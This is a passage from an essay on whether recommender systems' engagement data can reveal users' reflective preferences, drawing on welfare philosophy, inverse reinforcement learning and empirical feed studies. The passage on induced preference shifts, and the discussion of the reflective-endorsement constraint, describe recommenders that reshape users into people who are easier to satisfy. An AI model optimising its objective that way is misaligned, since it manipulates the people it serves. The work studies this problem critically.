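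Harsanyi provides a partial safeguard. He was answering the complaint that utilitarianism would forbid anyone to read a book for fun when they could be helping the poor. His answer was that people value free choice itself, so a theory should add some "procedural utility" V to the value of outcomes. Suppose the best activity has an outcome worth W\* and the one a person would rather do has an outcome worth W\*\*. Her own choice is permissible if

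W\*\* + V ≥ W\*

The same term could apply to an app that rearranges people's evenings for their benefit. Even if the book is slightly better for the nurse, the improvement may be worth less to her than deciding for herself how to spend the evening. The formula doesn't specify the size of V, so a committee determined to set it low could still do so.

A company cannot use Gul and Pesendorfer's defence to claim that its recommendations benefit people. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that researchers who study recommender systems usually claim that a system makes users better off by estimating their preferences and recommending items that satisfy them. The paper calls this justification "severely undertheorized and defective", because the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related and relies on economic theories that later work in behavioural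 science and philosophy contradicts. If "she prefers the videos" means only that she chooses them, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, industry's data come close to capturing the nurse's preferences, but that does not show whether the app is good for her. To claim that it is, the company needs a theory of welfare, and most available theories that start from preferences idealize them in some way.

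### Is there a settled preference to find?

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden doubt that idealizing a person would uncover one set of preferences. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), they criticize behavioural economists who treat people's biases as a psychological shell around a rational agent, whose consistent preferences an economist can recover by stripping away the errors. Suppose a cafeteria customer chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. Infante and colleagues argue that perfect information, attention and self-control would not determine which he would choose. He may feel more like cake when he sees cake first, and that is not an error of reasoning.

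Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from a large body of psychological evidence that people construct preferences through interaction with tools, media and other people. For example, people express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them. They view a medical treatment more favourably when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. After choosing something, they often come to value it more. Kanwal and Tran infer that a recommender or chatbot helps produce the signals it learns from. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are as well as what they do.

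Kanwal and Tran report that choosing changes preferences most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain, so the evidence doesn't show that people have no settled preferences. The nurse may have no fixed view on baking versus Portugal but a very firm one on whether an app should be allowed to keep her up until three.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences, such as having a first child, that a person cannot imagine accurately beforehand and that change what she cares about. Before the birth she lacks the information she needs to form an informed preference, and afterwards she judges the choice with preferences that having the child helped to create. Spending an hour with a book is hardly such an experience, but the decision facing the man who asked a chatbot about opening a bicycle repair shop may be closer to Paul's cases. Paul suggests that people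 facing such choices can ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like, which they can answer in advance.

Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* offers a way to compare lives despite such changes. Bykvist argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while leading it, and that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant. The nurse's admiration for readers would then carry no weight unless she became one. The risk is that a system could score well by turning people into whoever is easiest to please. Writers on public policy face the same problem on a larger scale, because environmental policies can also change what people want. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) accepts that the problem threatens standard welfare economics and looks for assumptions that would still justify relying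 on preferences.

Some evidence that reflection works assumes that a reflective preference exists. Nagaraj simulated a choice between a practical car and a luxury car with two AI agents, one of which he had biased towards luxury. General advice about practicality did not sway the biased agent, but prompting it to reflect on its own values after it had chosen did. However, he had also given that agent a "reflective" preference for the practical car, so his simulation cannot answer Infante and colleagues' question of whether human buyers have one.

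### Letting the person choose the method

On a procedural account, an answer is someone's reflective preference because she reached it by a method she authorizes, so there doesn't need to be a hidden preference for the method to uncover. Similarly, two people who agree to arbitration can accept the arbitrator's figure without believing that the right figure existed beforehand. The nurse might tell her app to ask her about her viewing on Sundays and never at eleven at night, to show her the past month first, and to drop the arrangement if she changes her mind. Her answers would then have authority even if she had no view until the app asked.

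Yudkowsky's proposal has a procedural element too, because the AI would extrapolate people's wishes as they would want them extrapolated. Nagaraj adds a psychological reason for leaving people in charge of the process. People tend to value outcomes more, and regret them less, when they feel the decision was theirs.

Kanwal and Tran turn some of these ideas into constraints on an AI system. The one they call reflective endorsement requires that

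D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the person's whole interaction with the system, and θ_T is her preferences at the end of it. D measures how dissatisfied she would be looking back, and ε is the maximum dissatisfaction allowed. Another constraint limits the total conflict over time between her layers of preference, which run from momentary wants through goals and identity to abstract values.

An app could satisfy either constraint in a bad way. It could turn the nurse into someone who no longer cares about books, and she would look back with no regret. It could also reduce her inner conflict by persuading her that she was never much of a reader, instead of helping her read. Kanwal and Tran therefore also call for limits on manipulation and for changes in values to be soundly based on what people know, and these conditions seem to provide most of the protection. They also discuss a much stricter test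 by Micah Carroll and colleagues, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Inaction always passes this test, and they expect it would often be the only recommendation in realistic cases.

Authorization can lead to a regress, because the nurse could ask whether she would authorize the method on reflection, and then which method should answer that question. In practice she has to stop somewhere, as patients do when they consent to surgery after talking with the surgeon. Stopping seems reasonable if she understands the arrangement and can leave it, but much less reasonable if she "authorized" it by accepting an app's default settings.

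Two methods that the nurse would accept might also give different answers, in which case the system could do less. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a paper on recommending where to go and how to get there, proposes that a recommender abstain or suggest something more conservative when it can't predict with confidence that a recommendation would leave the user better off. The nurse's app, for example, could stop playing the next video automatically and wait for her to choose.

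### Are preferences the wrong target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) want to replace preferences as the target of alignment. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a system misses if it learns only the preferences. They also doubt that people can always put their values on a single scale. The nurse, for example, may care about both rest and learning without having a fixed rate for trading one against the other. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives every option one score, which implies such a rate even if she has none.

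Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role and that its stakeholders would negotiate. A narrow tool should meet the standards of its task, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Human roles already work somewhat like this. A librarian who sees the nurse looking at cookbooks can help her find a good one without a theory of her true self. He mentions the history of Portugal if she has asked about it before, and he doesn't push more cookbooks on her when she leaves.

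Role standards can also protect other people, whereas satisfying one user's reflective preferences might not. Harsanyi addressed this problem in his own theory by excluding sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility, even when they are among someone's true preferences. He argued that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to idealized preferences. Someone has to decide what counts as full information, or whether a condition such as addiction disqualifies a choice, and a ranking of options does not contain the answer. Even choosing which questions to ask takes some theory of value. To find out whether a person values integrity, for example, an interviewer has to know to ask about cases where telling the truth would be unkind. A ranking also leaves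 out people's reasons, so putting a career before relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure.

They recommend "thick models of value", which are structured representations of what people care about, why they care about it and how their values support one another. The word "thick" comes partly from philosophy, where thick concepts such as cruelty and courage both describe and evaluate, while thin ones such as goodness only evaluate. If a user asks about health, an assistant with a thick model might infer that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. A model of the nurse could record that she values curiosity, and that she rests so that she can look after her patients properly. The baking videos would then be one of several ways for her to rest, and knowing this is more useful to a recommender than knowing that she "prefers" the videos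 or the book.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Kanwal and Tran object that the proposal describes what coherence between values and institutions should look like but gives no mechanism for training or controlling a system to achieve it. Edelman and colleagues want their models to separate values such as love and community from tastes, fads and addictions. They compare this to how a grammar constrains a language, and say that it leaves people and communities free to decide which values to endorse. Berlin's worry still applies, because someone has to judge whether an hour of baking videos is a taste or part of a life the nurse values, and she seems the best person to do it. A designer who asks her is again collecting a considered judgement, though with a better idea of what to ask and a fuller way to record the answer.

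## Can reflective preferences be inferred from behaviour alone?

Collecting considered judgements is slow, and most people won't answer many questions about what they watch, but companies already have years of viewing records. If a large enough model could infer from those records what people would say on reflection, a defender of premise 2 could admit that engagement differs from reflective preferences and still claim that industry has all the data it needs to learn them.

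### Two users with one viewing history

Suppose an app offers Ana and Ben a celebrity gossip clip every evening. Ana values the clip at +1 on reflection and feels no habitual pull towards it. Ben values it at -1 on reflection because it leaves him irritable, but after a year of watching such clips he feels a pull of +2. If the chance that someone watches depends only on the sum of value and pull, Ana and Ben will behave identically. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each watches on 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 73%, of evenings.

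A million more evenings of data or a larger neural network would let the company estimate the 73% very precisely. But the extra data would fit a value of +1 with a pull of 0, a value of -1 with a pull of +2, and a value of +4 with a pull of -3 equally well, because each pair adds up to 1. The company therefore couldn't use this data to tell Ana, who is better off by 1 after each viewing, from Ben, who is worse off by 1.

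An experiment could help. If the company turns off autoplay and this removes Ben's pull entirely, his total falls to -1 and he watches on only 27% of evenings, while Ana carries on as before. The company can conclude that Ben didn't value the clips if it assumes that autoplay affects pull and not value. But if Ben watches while washing up and likes not having to touch the screen, the same fall means the company took away something he wanted.

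Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, design a recommender around almost the same equation. They call an item's inherent value to the user its enrichment, u, and its immediate appeal its temptation, v. The user picks the option with the highest

λu + (1 - λ)v

where λ is the weight the user gives to enrichment. With λ = 0.5, Ana and Ben both give the clip a score of 0.5. To tell such users apart, Anwar and colleagues add ratings, and assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. If λ rises to 0.8 for ratings, Ana's score becomes 0.8 and Ben's becomes -0.4. If people rate as impulsively as they watch, the two scores are equal again, and viewing records alone cannot show which is the case.

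Their model also includes what else the user could be doing. One of the three once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched after four months, but finally watched it on a fifteen-hour flight. Someone who saw only the Netflix records might have concluded that this customer didn't care for the film.

### The bowl of chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out what happens over a whole session when a platform confuses what users value with what pulls them in. They start with a party guest who notices that he has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. His host might conclude that he loves chips and refill the bowl, even though he is hoping the host will move it away. If the bowl had held salad, he might have welcomed the refill.

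Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform, like the host, means well. It aims only to make its users happy, but it observes only their behaviour. Any harm in the model therefore comes from treating behaviour as preference, and would remain if the platform carried no advertising. This counts against premise 3, because better incentives would not be enough to close the gap.

In the model, two decision-makers share control of the user. System 1 is impulsive, and whenever an item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. System 2 thinks ahead, but it can end the session only after an item that fails to appeal to system 1. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place, allowing for the time that system 1 is likely to waste. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences. The model has four parameters:

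- v̄, the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested
- W, the value to system 2 of spending the same time on something else
- q, the "span": the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants to continue
- p, the "moreishness": the probability that an item appeals to system 1

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 - q) items on average and gains v̄ - W from each. After that it gets nothing from the content, but the user keeps watching until an item fails to appeal to system 1, which takes another p/(1 - p) items on average and costs W each time. The expected session length T and the expected utility S are therefore

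E[T] = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

E[S] = (v̄ - W)/(1 - q) - pW/(1 - p)

If the second expression is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose W = 1, v̄ = 1.5, q = 0.9 and p = 0.5. The user is interested for ten items and then watches one more than she wanted. Her session lasts 11 items, and her utility is 10 × 0.5 - 1 = 4. The table compares this with three changes the platform might make.

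| Version | p | q | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Content that holds her interest for longer | 0.5 | 0.923 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More moreish content | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more moreish content | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A/B tests of the two middle versions would both show average session length rising from 11 to 14 items, although one change helps the user and the other takes away three quarters of her utility. If the platform kept making its content more moreish, sessions would reach 15 items when p reached 5/6, and her utility would be zero. At a slightly higher p, she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. This may be why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

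A company has the length of every session as well as the average, but in this model the full record doesn't help. A session is a spell of interest, whose length depends on q, followed by an overrun, whose length depends on p, and the distribution of the total stays the same if p and q are swapped. A second user with q = 0.5 and p = 0.9 gets much more from each item, with v̄ = 6. On average, she is interested for two items and overruns by nine. Her sessions therefore also average 11 items, and their lengths have the same distribution as the original user's. But her utility is 2 × 5 - 9 = 1, instead of 4.

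Engagement is sometimes a good guide, though. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing session length gives users nearly as much utility as they could get. Moreish content may also be more enjoyable. If q = 0.5 and an item's value rises steadily from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1, more moreishness benefits the user until p is about 0.29, harms her after that, and drives her away at about 0.85. Her sessions keep getting longer until she leaves, so session length can't be used to detect the point at which more moreishness starts to harm her.

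A platform can also lengthen sessions at the user's expense without making anything more moreish, by showing her items that are worth less to her but hold her interest for longer. A man who wants to fix his brakes may sit through ten instructional videos because the platform never showed him the one short video that would have been enough.

Even without padding or impulse, clicks don't measure how much people get from what they click on. Suppose that out of a hundred new users, ninety would watch a comedy clip worth 1 to each of them, and twenty would watch a lecture on medieval bridges worth 10 to each. A platform that shows only the item with more clicks will choose the comedy, for a total value of 90 instead of 200. If it shows both and everyone picks the item they value more, the total rises to at least 270, and the platform loses no clicks and learns who prefers the lecture. So more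 careful use of behavioural data can recover some of the lost value. But if the platform has room for only one item, it needs to know how much more each lecture view is worth, and the log records every view as one click.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at behaviour when system 2 is more likely to be in control. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the content has probably become more moreish. A reminder to take a break is also informative, because users who are still interested tend to carry on, while those who are merely hooked tend to leave. But these inferences depend on the designer's view of how the feature affects people, and the researchers concede that such effects "cannot be inferred from data alone".

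### Any behaviour fits any preference

Real behaviour is much richer than session lengths, so a complete record of it might reveal preferences better. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer with the best possible record, which is a person's policy: what the person would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. The observer tries to infer the person's reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants to take it. This is called inverse reinforcement learning.

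Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" for whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including his biases, his forgetfulness and the limits of his willpower. In their notation a planner takes in a reward function and puts out a policy:

planner(reward) = policy

The observer knows the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is trivial because one can choose a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. The man with the video app may want to watch referee arguments and be good at finding them, or he may want to live as a monk and be very bad at acting on that preference.

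Scientists face a similar problem whenever they fit a curve to data, since infinitely many curves pass through the same points, and they usually prefer the simplest one. This preference is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann define the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they describe three absurd explanations that would fit anyone:

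- He wants nothing and just carries out his policy.
- At every moment, he wants to do exactly what he does.
- At every moment, he wants to avoid exactly what he does, and he always picks the action he likes least.

Given a program for the man's policy, a programmer needs only a little extra code to write any of these. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because a short program can compute the policy from the explanation. The three absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. (The one on which he always wants what he does is revealed preference in its crudest form.)

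We can alter the correct explanation in a similar way, by reversing the sign of everything the man wants and adding a step to his planner that reverses it back. He behaves exactly as before, and the program is only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell what he wants from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the correct explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, and they give several reasons. An accurate account of someone's biases has to include a lot of detail, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it affects what she will pay for wine less. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change her mind, so the account needs judgements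 that her policy doesn't settle. Finally, nobody has found a simple recipe for such an account despite a very long search, though one may exist. Even if the conjecture is false and the correct explanation is roughly as simple as the absurd ones, that doesn't give the observer a way to pick it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann also don't claim that preferences are impossible to learn. People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which people did not learn from observation alone.

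In one of their examples, a poker player, Alice, has a very strong hand and calls (matches the bet) instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out that her opponent, Bob, probably has worse cards. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his cards are better. In this hand the two wants are opposites, but both lead her to call. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but an observer who draws the obvious conclusion is already relying on normative assumptions. Examining how she decides would also help, if the observer could tell what each part of the process represented.

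Large language models have probably picked up many of humanity's normative assumptions from its writing, and a defender of premise 2 may cite this in reply. But a company that used such a model to interpret viewing records would be relying on what people have written about wanting and regretting things, and someone would have to decide that this testimony should sometimes overrule the clicks. The company's advantage in click data would matter less than the quality of that decision, which outside researchers can study without a million users.

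### Building in the biases

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to supply the missing assumptions. In two papers from 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman assumed that people have certain known biases, and estimated the biases and preferences together. One bias was hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience in which the value of a reward falls steeply over a short delay and more gently after that.

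For example, suppose the man with the video app divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the number of hours until he gets it. (The numbers are invented.) Watching football at ten o'clock is worth 4 to him, and feeling rested an hour later is worth 6. At seven o'clock, the football is three hours away and worth 4/4 = 1, while the rest is four hours away and worth 6/5 = 1.2, so he plans to go to bed instead of watching and sets an alarm to remind himself. At ten o'clock, the football is worth 4 and the rest 6/2 = 3, so he watches. An observer who sees both the alarm and the viewing can explain them with this one formula. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a method that expects only random errors goes wrong when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly.

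This approach needs the right list of biases, and someone has to decide that impatience is a bias. A person who thinks that the man at ten o'clock knows best could accept the same formula and draw the opposite conclusion. Impatience is also the wrong explanation if the man watches out of habit, because he is in bed with his phone, regardless of any reward. A model without habit would probably overestimate how much he values the football or how impatient he is, and it could still predict his evenings fairly well while being wrong about what he wants.

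In the 2019 paper that he mentioned in his reply to Critch, Rohin Shah and his colleagues tried to learn human biases instead of listing them. Armstrong and Mindermann, who discuss an early version, call it a promising first attempt that relies on two assumptions. One is that people are close to "noisily rational", meaning that they choose better options more often but make random errors. The other is that the system can learn how a person plans from tasks where researchers already know what the person wants. Addiction may violate the first assumption, since an addict's choices can be consistently bad by his own standards. The second fails if a person plans sensibly in a laboratory but differently at home in bed.

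Behaviour alone can be enough, given a strong assumption about how the user chooses. Yao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, study a user who learns what she likes by trying things. The system sees only whether she accepts or rejects each recommendation, not how much she enjoyed it. If she rejects an option only when her experience shows that another is clearly better, they prove that the system can identify her best option with any chosen probability of error δ. The number of recommendations needed grows in proportion to 1/δ, whereas it would grow only with log(1/δ) if the system could see her enjoyment. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes roughly ten times as many recommendations, compared with one and a half times as many if her enjoyment were visible.

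The algorithm depends mostly on the assumption about rejections. Ben rarely rejects the gossip clips, although he knows he'd be happier without them, so the algorithm would keep gossip as a candidate for his best option.

### Using return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and two colleagues at Meta (2024) take up Kleinberg and colleagues' idea of two systems but look for signs of utility between sessions instead of within them. They reason that impulse may bring people back to an app soon after a session, while real value keeps bringing them back over the long run.

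They model visits as a Hawkes process, a type of random process in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. At time t, the rate at which a user opens the app is

rate(t) = μ + Σ [a₁b₁ exp(-b₁(t - t′)) + a₂b₂ exp(-b₂(t - t′))]

Here μ is the user's base rate, and the sum covers all past sessions, each at a time t′. A session's impulsive effect has size a₁ and decays at rate b₁, and its effect through utility has size a₂ and decays at rate b₂. Both sizes depend on how well the session's items matched the user's impulsive and considered tastes.

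The method depends on b₁ being larger than b₂, so that the impulsive effect fades faster than the utility effect. If the impulsive effect halves every two hours and the utility effect halves every week, less than a thousandth of the first remains after a day, compared with about 91% of the second. Visits on later days would therefore mostly reflect utility. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under what they call mild conditions, standard statistical estimation can recover the two effects separately. In their experiments, ranking items by estimated utility alone greatly increased users' utility compared with ranking by engagement, but the users were synthetic and their visits followed the model.

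This is an advance on PrefRec, which rewarded any increase in visits. The theorem shows that data can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but calling the slow one "utility" is a normative assumption. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction, in which someone's visits may have little to do with his experience of the app. Habit can also produce a slow effect. If Ben opens the app every night for a year because it has become part of going to bed, the method would count that effect as utility. It could also miss the utility of the brake-repair clip, because if the clip works, the man has no reason to come back for more.

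### When the system changes the preference

So far, Ana's and Ben's values have stayed the same while the company tried to estimate them. But Ben may have felt no pull towards gossip before the app started offering it, and in another year he may come to value it as well.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use simulations to study how recommenders change users' preferences. They argue that a recommender trained for long-term engagement has an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, for example because more content matches them. This can happen without anyone intending it.

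Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences could vary along a single line and changed according to a model from earlier research. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning moved the users' preferences towards one spot. A recommender that optimized only for current preferences did the same to a lesser degree. When recommendations were random, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other end of the line. Carroll and colleagues used this drift as a rough stand-in for how people would change without a recommender.

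They then measure how far a recommender departs from such a baseline. For the items a user chose, they compare how much she values them under her new preferences with how much she would have valued them under the baseline ones. A large difference means she likes her feed mostly because the feed changed her. In their evaluation, the recommender trained by reinforcement learning did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, and the short-sighted one did 40% worse than one they had trained to avoid such shifts.

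The size of these effects depends on the simulation, and Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much such undesirable influence occurs in practice. But before releasing a new recommender, a company could use their method to train a model on past interactions and forecast how the recommender would change users' preferences. This is a good use of industry's data, and few outsiders could do it as well.

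However, the method assumes that the company already knows how people choose, given their preferences. It can therefore misclassify a growing habit as a changing preference, as an observer might with Ben. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same ambiguity in advertising. When someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, the purchase could mean either that he now wants the product or that the advert overrode what he wanted.

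Choosing the baseline also takes judgement. Carroll and colleagues intend it to be cautious, and accept that it will penalize some harmless recommenders. If an app suggested the history of Portugal to the nurse and she came to love reading after six difficult weeks, her preferences would end up far from where random recommendations would have left them. The method would flag both her change and Ben's year of gossip for investigation, and someone would then have to find out which of them was glad of the change.

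## How far does engagement diverge from what feed users say they want?

Ana and Ben leave identical viewing records, but a researcher could still ask each of them about the clip. Several teams have done something similar with real feeds, comparing what a ranking promotes, or what people click on, with what the same people say about it. The size of these effects matters as much as their direction, because a defender of premise 2 could accept that engagement and reflective preferences differ in theory and still expect the difference to be small in practice.

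### What Twitter's ranking added

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two versions of each participant's Twitter feed in February 2023. They recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least fifty accounts. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's personalized feed, covering the screen so that nobody read them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, shuffled together. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

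The chronological feed already reflects something people chose deliberately, which is whom to follow. If the personalized feed is angrier than that, the participants' taste for angry accounts can't be the whole explanation. (It isn't a perfectly clean baseline, because over the years the ranking also influences whom people follow.)

The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the answers varied within the chronological feed. If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.2 SD would mean that a random tweet from the higher-scoring feed would score higher than a random tweet from the other feed about 56% of the time.

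| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | -0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | -0.18 |

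The ranking promoted anger far more strongly than anything people said they wanted. The results were similar when GPT-4 judged the tweets instead of readers, which suggests that the finding doesn't depend on readers misjudging how angry an author was.

The last two rows show that people wanted the political tweets chosen by the ranking less than those in the chronological feed, but slightly preferred its choices overall, which suggests that it did a little better with everything else. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed. The ranking therefore increased both time spent and stated preference for the feed as a whole, although the preference gain of 0.06 SD is barely noticeable. For political tweets, the two measures moved in opposite directions.

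Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings partly by whether users come back. Readers reported more happiness (0.12 SD), but also more anger (0.27 SD), sadness and anxiety. A feed that heightens both pleasant and unpleasant emotions could keep people coming back even if they aren't glad that they do.

### Ranking by people's answers

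In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from readers' stated preferences. Each tweet scored 1 if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and -1 if the reader did not want more like it. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based feed, and more happiness.

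Most of the political improvement, though, came from showing readers fewer tweets by their political opponents. The new feed also had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on opponents stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about either side afterwards did not differ significantly between the new feed and the engagement-based one. A platform that adopted such a ranking might reinforce views that people already hold.

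Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility seemed to help. When Milli and colleagues did this, the feed had much less hostile content and didn't show people more of their own side. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible scores, so a feed can use tie-breaking to pursue a social aim without overriding anyone's answer.

The twenty-tweet pool limits what we can conclude from this. The engagement ranking had picked about half of the tweets, and a platform with thousands to choose from might find civil tweets by opponents that readers would welcome. But the test also overstated how accurately a platform could rank tweets by stated preference, because it used readers' actual answers about each tweet, which a platform would have to predict from occasional surveys.

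The result may also depend on which groups are involved. Milli and colleagues contrast it with work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues. In that work, ranking by stated preference showed people less of their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate, not purely impulsive. If so, slowing people down wouldn't remove it.

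### One post or the whole feed

Someone who doesn't want to see a particular tweet from a political opponent may still want to hear from the other side sometimes, and questions about one tweet at a time would not reveal this. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked twenty US social media users aged 19 to 24 about both single posts and whole feeds.

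The participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they naturally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but they hadn't engaged with such posts any more than with those from low-quality sources.

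Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had a gap, so they excluded four who showed none. Their results therefore can't show how common the gap is. They also gave participants deliberately different instructions for two sets of posts, asking them to react instinctively to one and to think about an ideal feed for the other. Those instructions would probably produce some difference even among people who are fairly content with what they click on.

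In the interviews, each participant chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided eighteen-year-old or a young conservative) and built a feed for that person from fifteen posts. One participant put Fox News and CNN next to each other so that the reader would see more than one kind of content. On average, these feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants favoured trustworthy sources, especially near the top of the feed, and mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement ranking did.

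This differs from the one-sided feed that Milli and colleagues got from people's answers, perhaps because of how Kim and colleagues set up their study. They deliberately included both sides in the fifteen posts and asked people to design for someone else, partly so that nobody would feel judged on their own habits. A person may think that an eighteen-year-old ought to see both sides and still want their own feed to show posts they agree with.

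Four of the twenty produced something close to an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, one of them reasoning that a company's goal is to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, so their feeds reflected their values poorly. Harsanyi's true preferences were meant to correct for this kind of missing information.

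### What people want to want

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built a recommender for each kind of preference. They define an ideal preference as one that a person wants to have, which is close to Frankfurt's second-order desire.

Khambatta and colleagues first asked 898 people to rate 52 posts of news articles on how much they "actually" wanted to read each one and how much they would "ideally" want to. Participants also said how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. The researchers trained models to use a person's reading and saving answers for 42 of the articles to predict that person's actual and ideal ratings of the other ten.

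In the preregistered main experiment, 6,488 new participants answered the questions about the 42 articles. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to receive the article one model predicted they would actually want most, the article the other model predicted they would ideally want most, or a random article. Participants could accept the recommendation or take a random article from the ten. Regardless of their choice, they then had to read the recommended article, so that the ratings afterwards didn't come only from people who had wanted it. The table compares the 2,504 people for whom the two models made different predictions.

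| | Recommendation by actual preference | Recommendation by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Serving ideal preferences therefore reduced clicks by almost a quarter. It also reduced enjoyment somewhat, which the paper's title leaves out. Whether the readers were better off depends on how much enjoyment matters, and someone who comes home exhausted might reasonably say it matters a lot.

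These differences are probably larger than a typical feed would produce, since Khambatta and colleagues chose the ten articles because they showed large gaps between actual and ideal preferences. For example, the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal. Even so, people often want to read what they think they should read. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly four in ten people would have received the same article from either model.

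Readers rated the articles immediately after reading them, only a few minutes after clicking, so the ratings reflect only slightly more hindsight than the clicks do. Someone who felt better off for reading the finance tips hadn't yet saved any money, and may have been judging the type of article rather than its effect on them.

Using ideal ratings from fewer than a thousand people, the researchers could predict strangers' ideal ratings fairly well, which matters for premise 3. A model's top choice was among the person's own top three of the ten at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. A company aiming at ideal preferences could start with a survey, but it would still have to find out whether ordinary behaviour predicts those preferences as well as answers about reading now and saving for later did.

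### Hiding hostile posts

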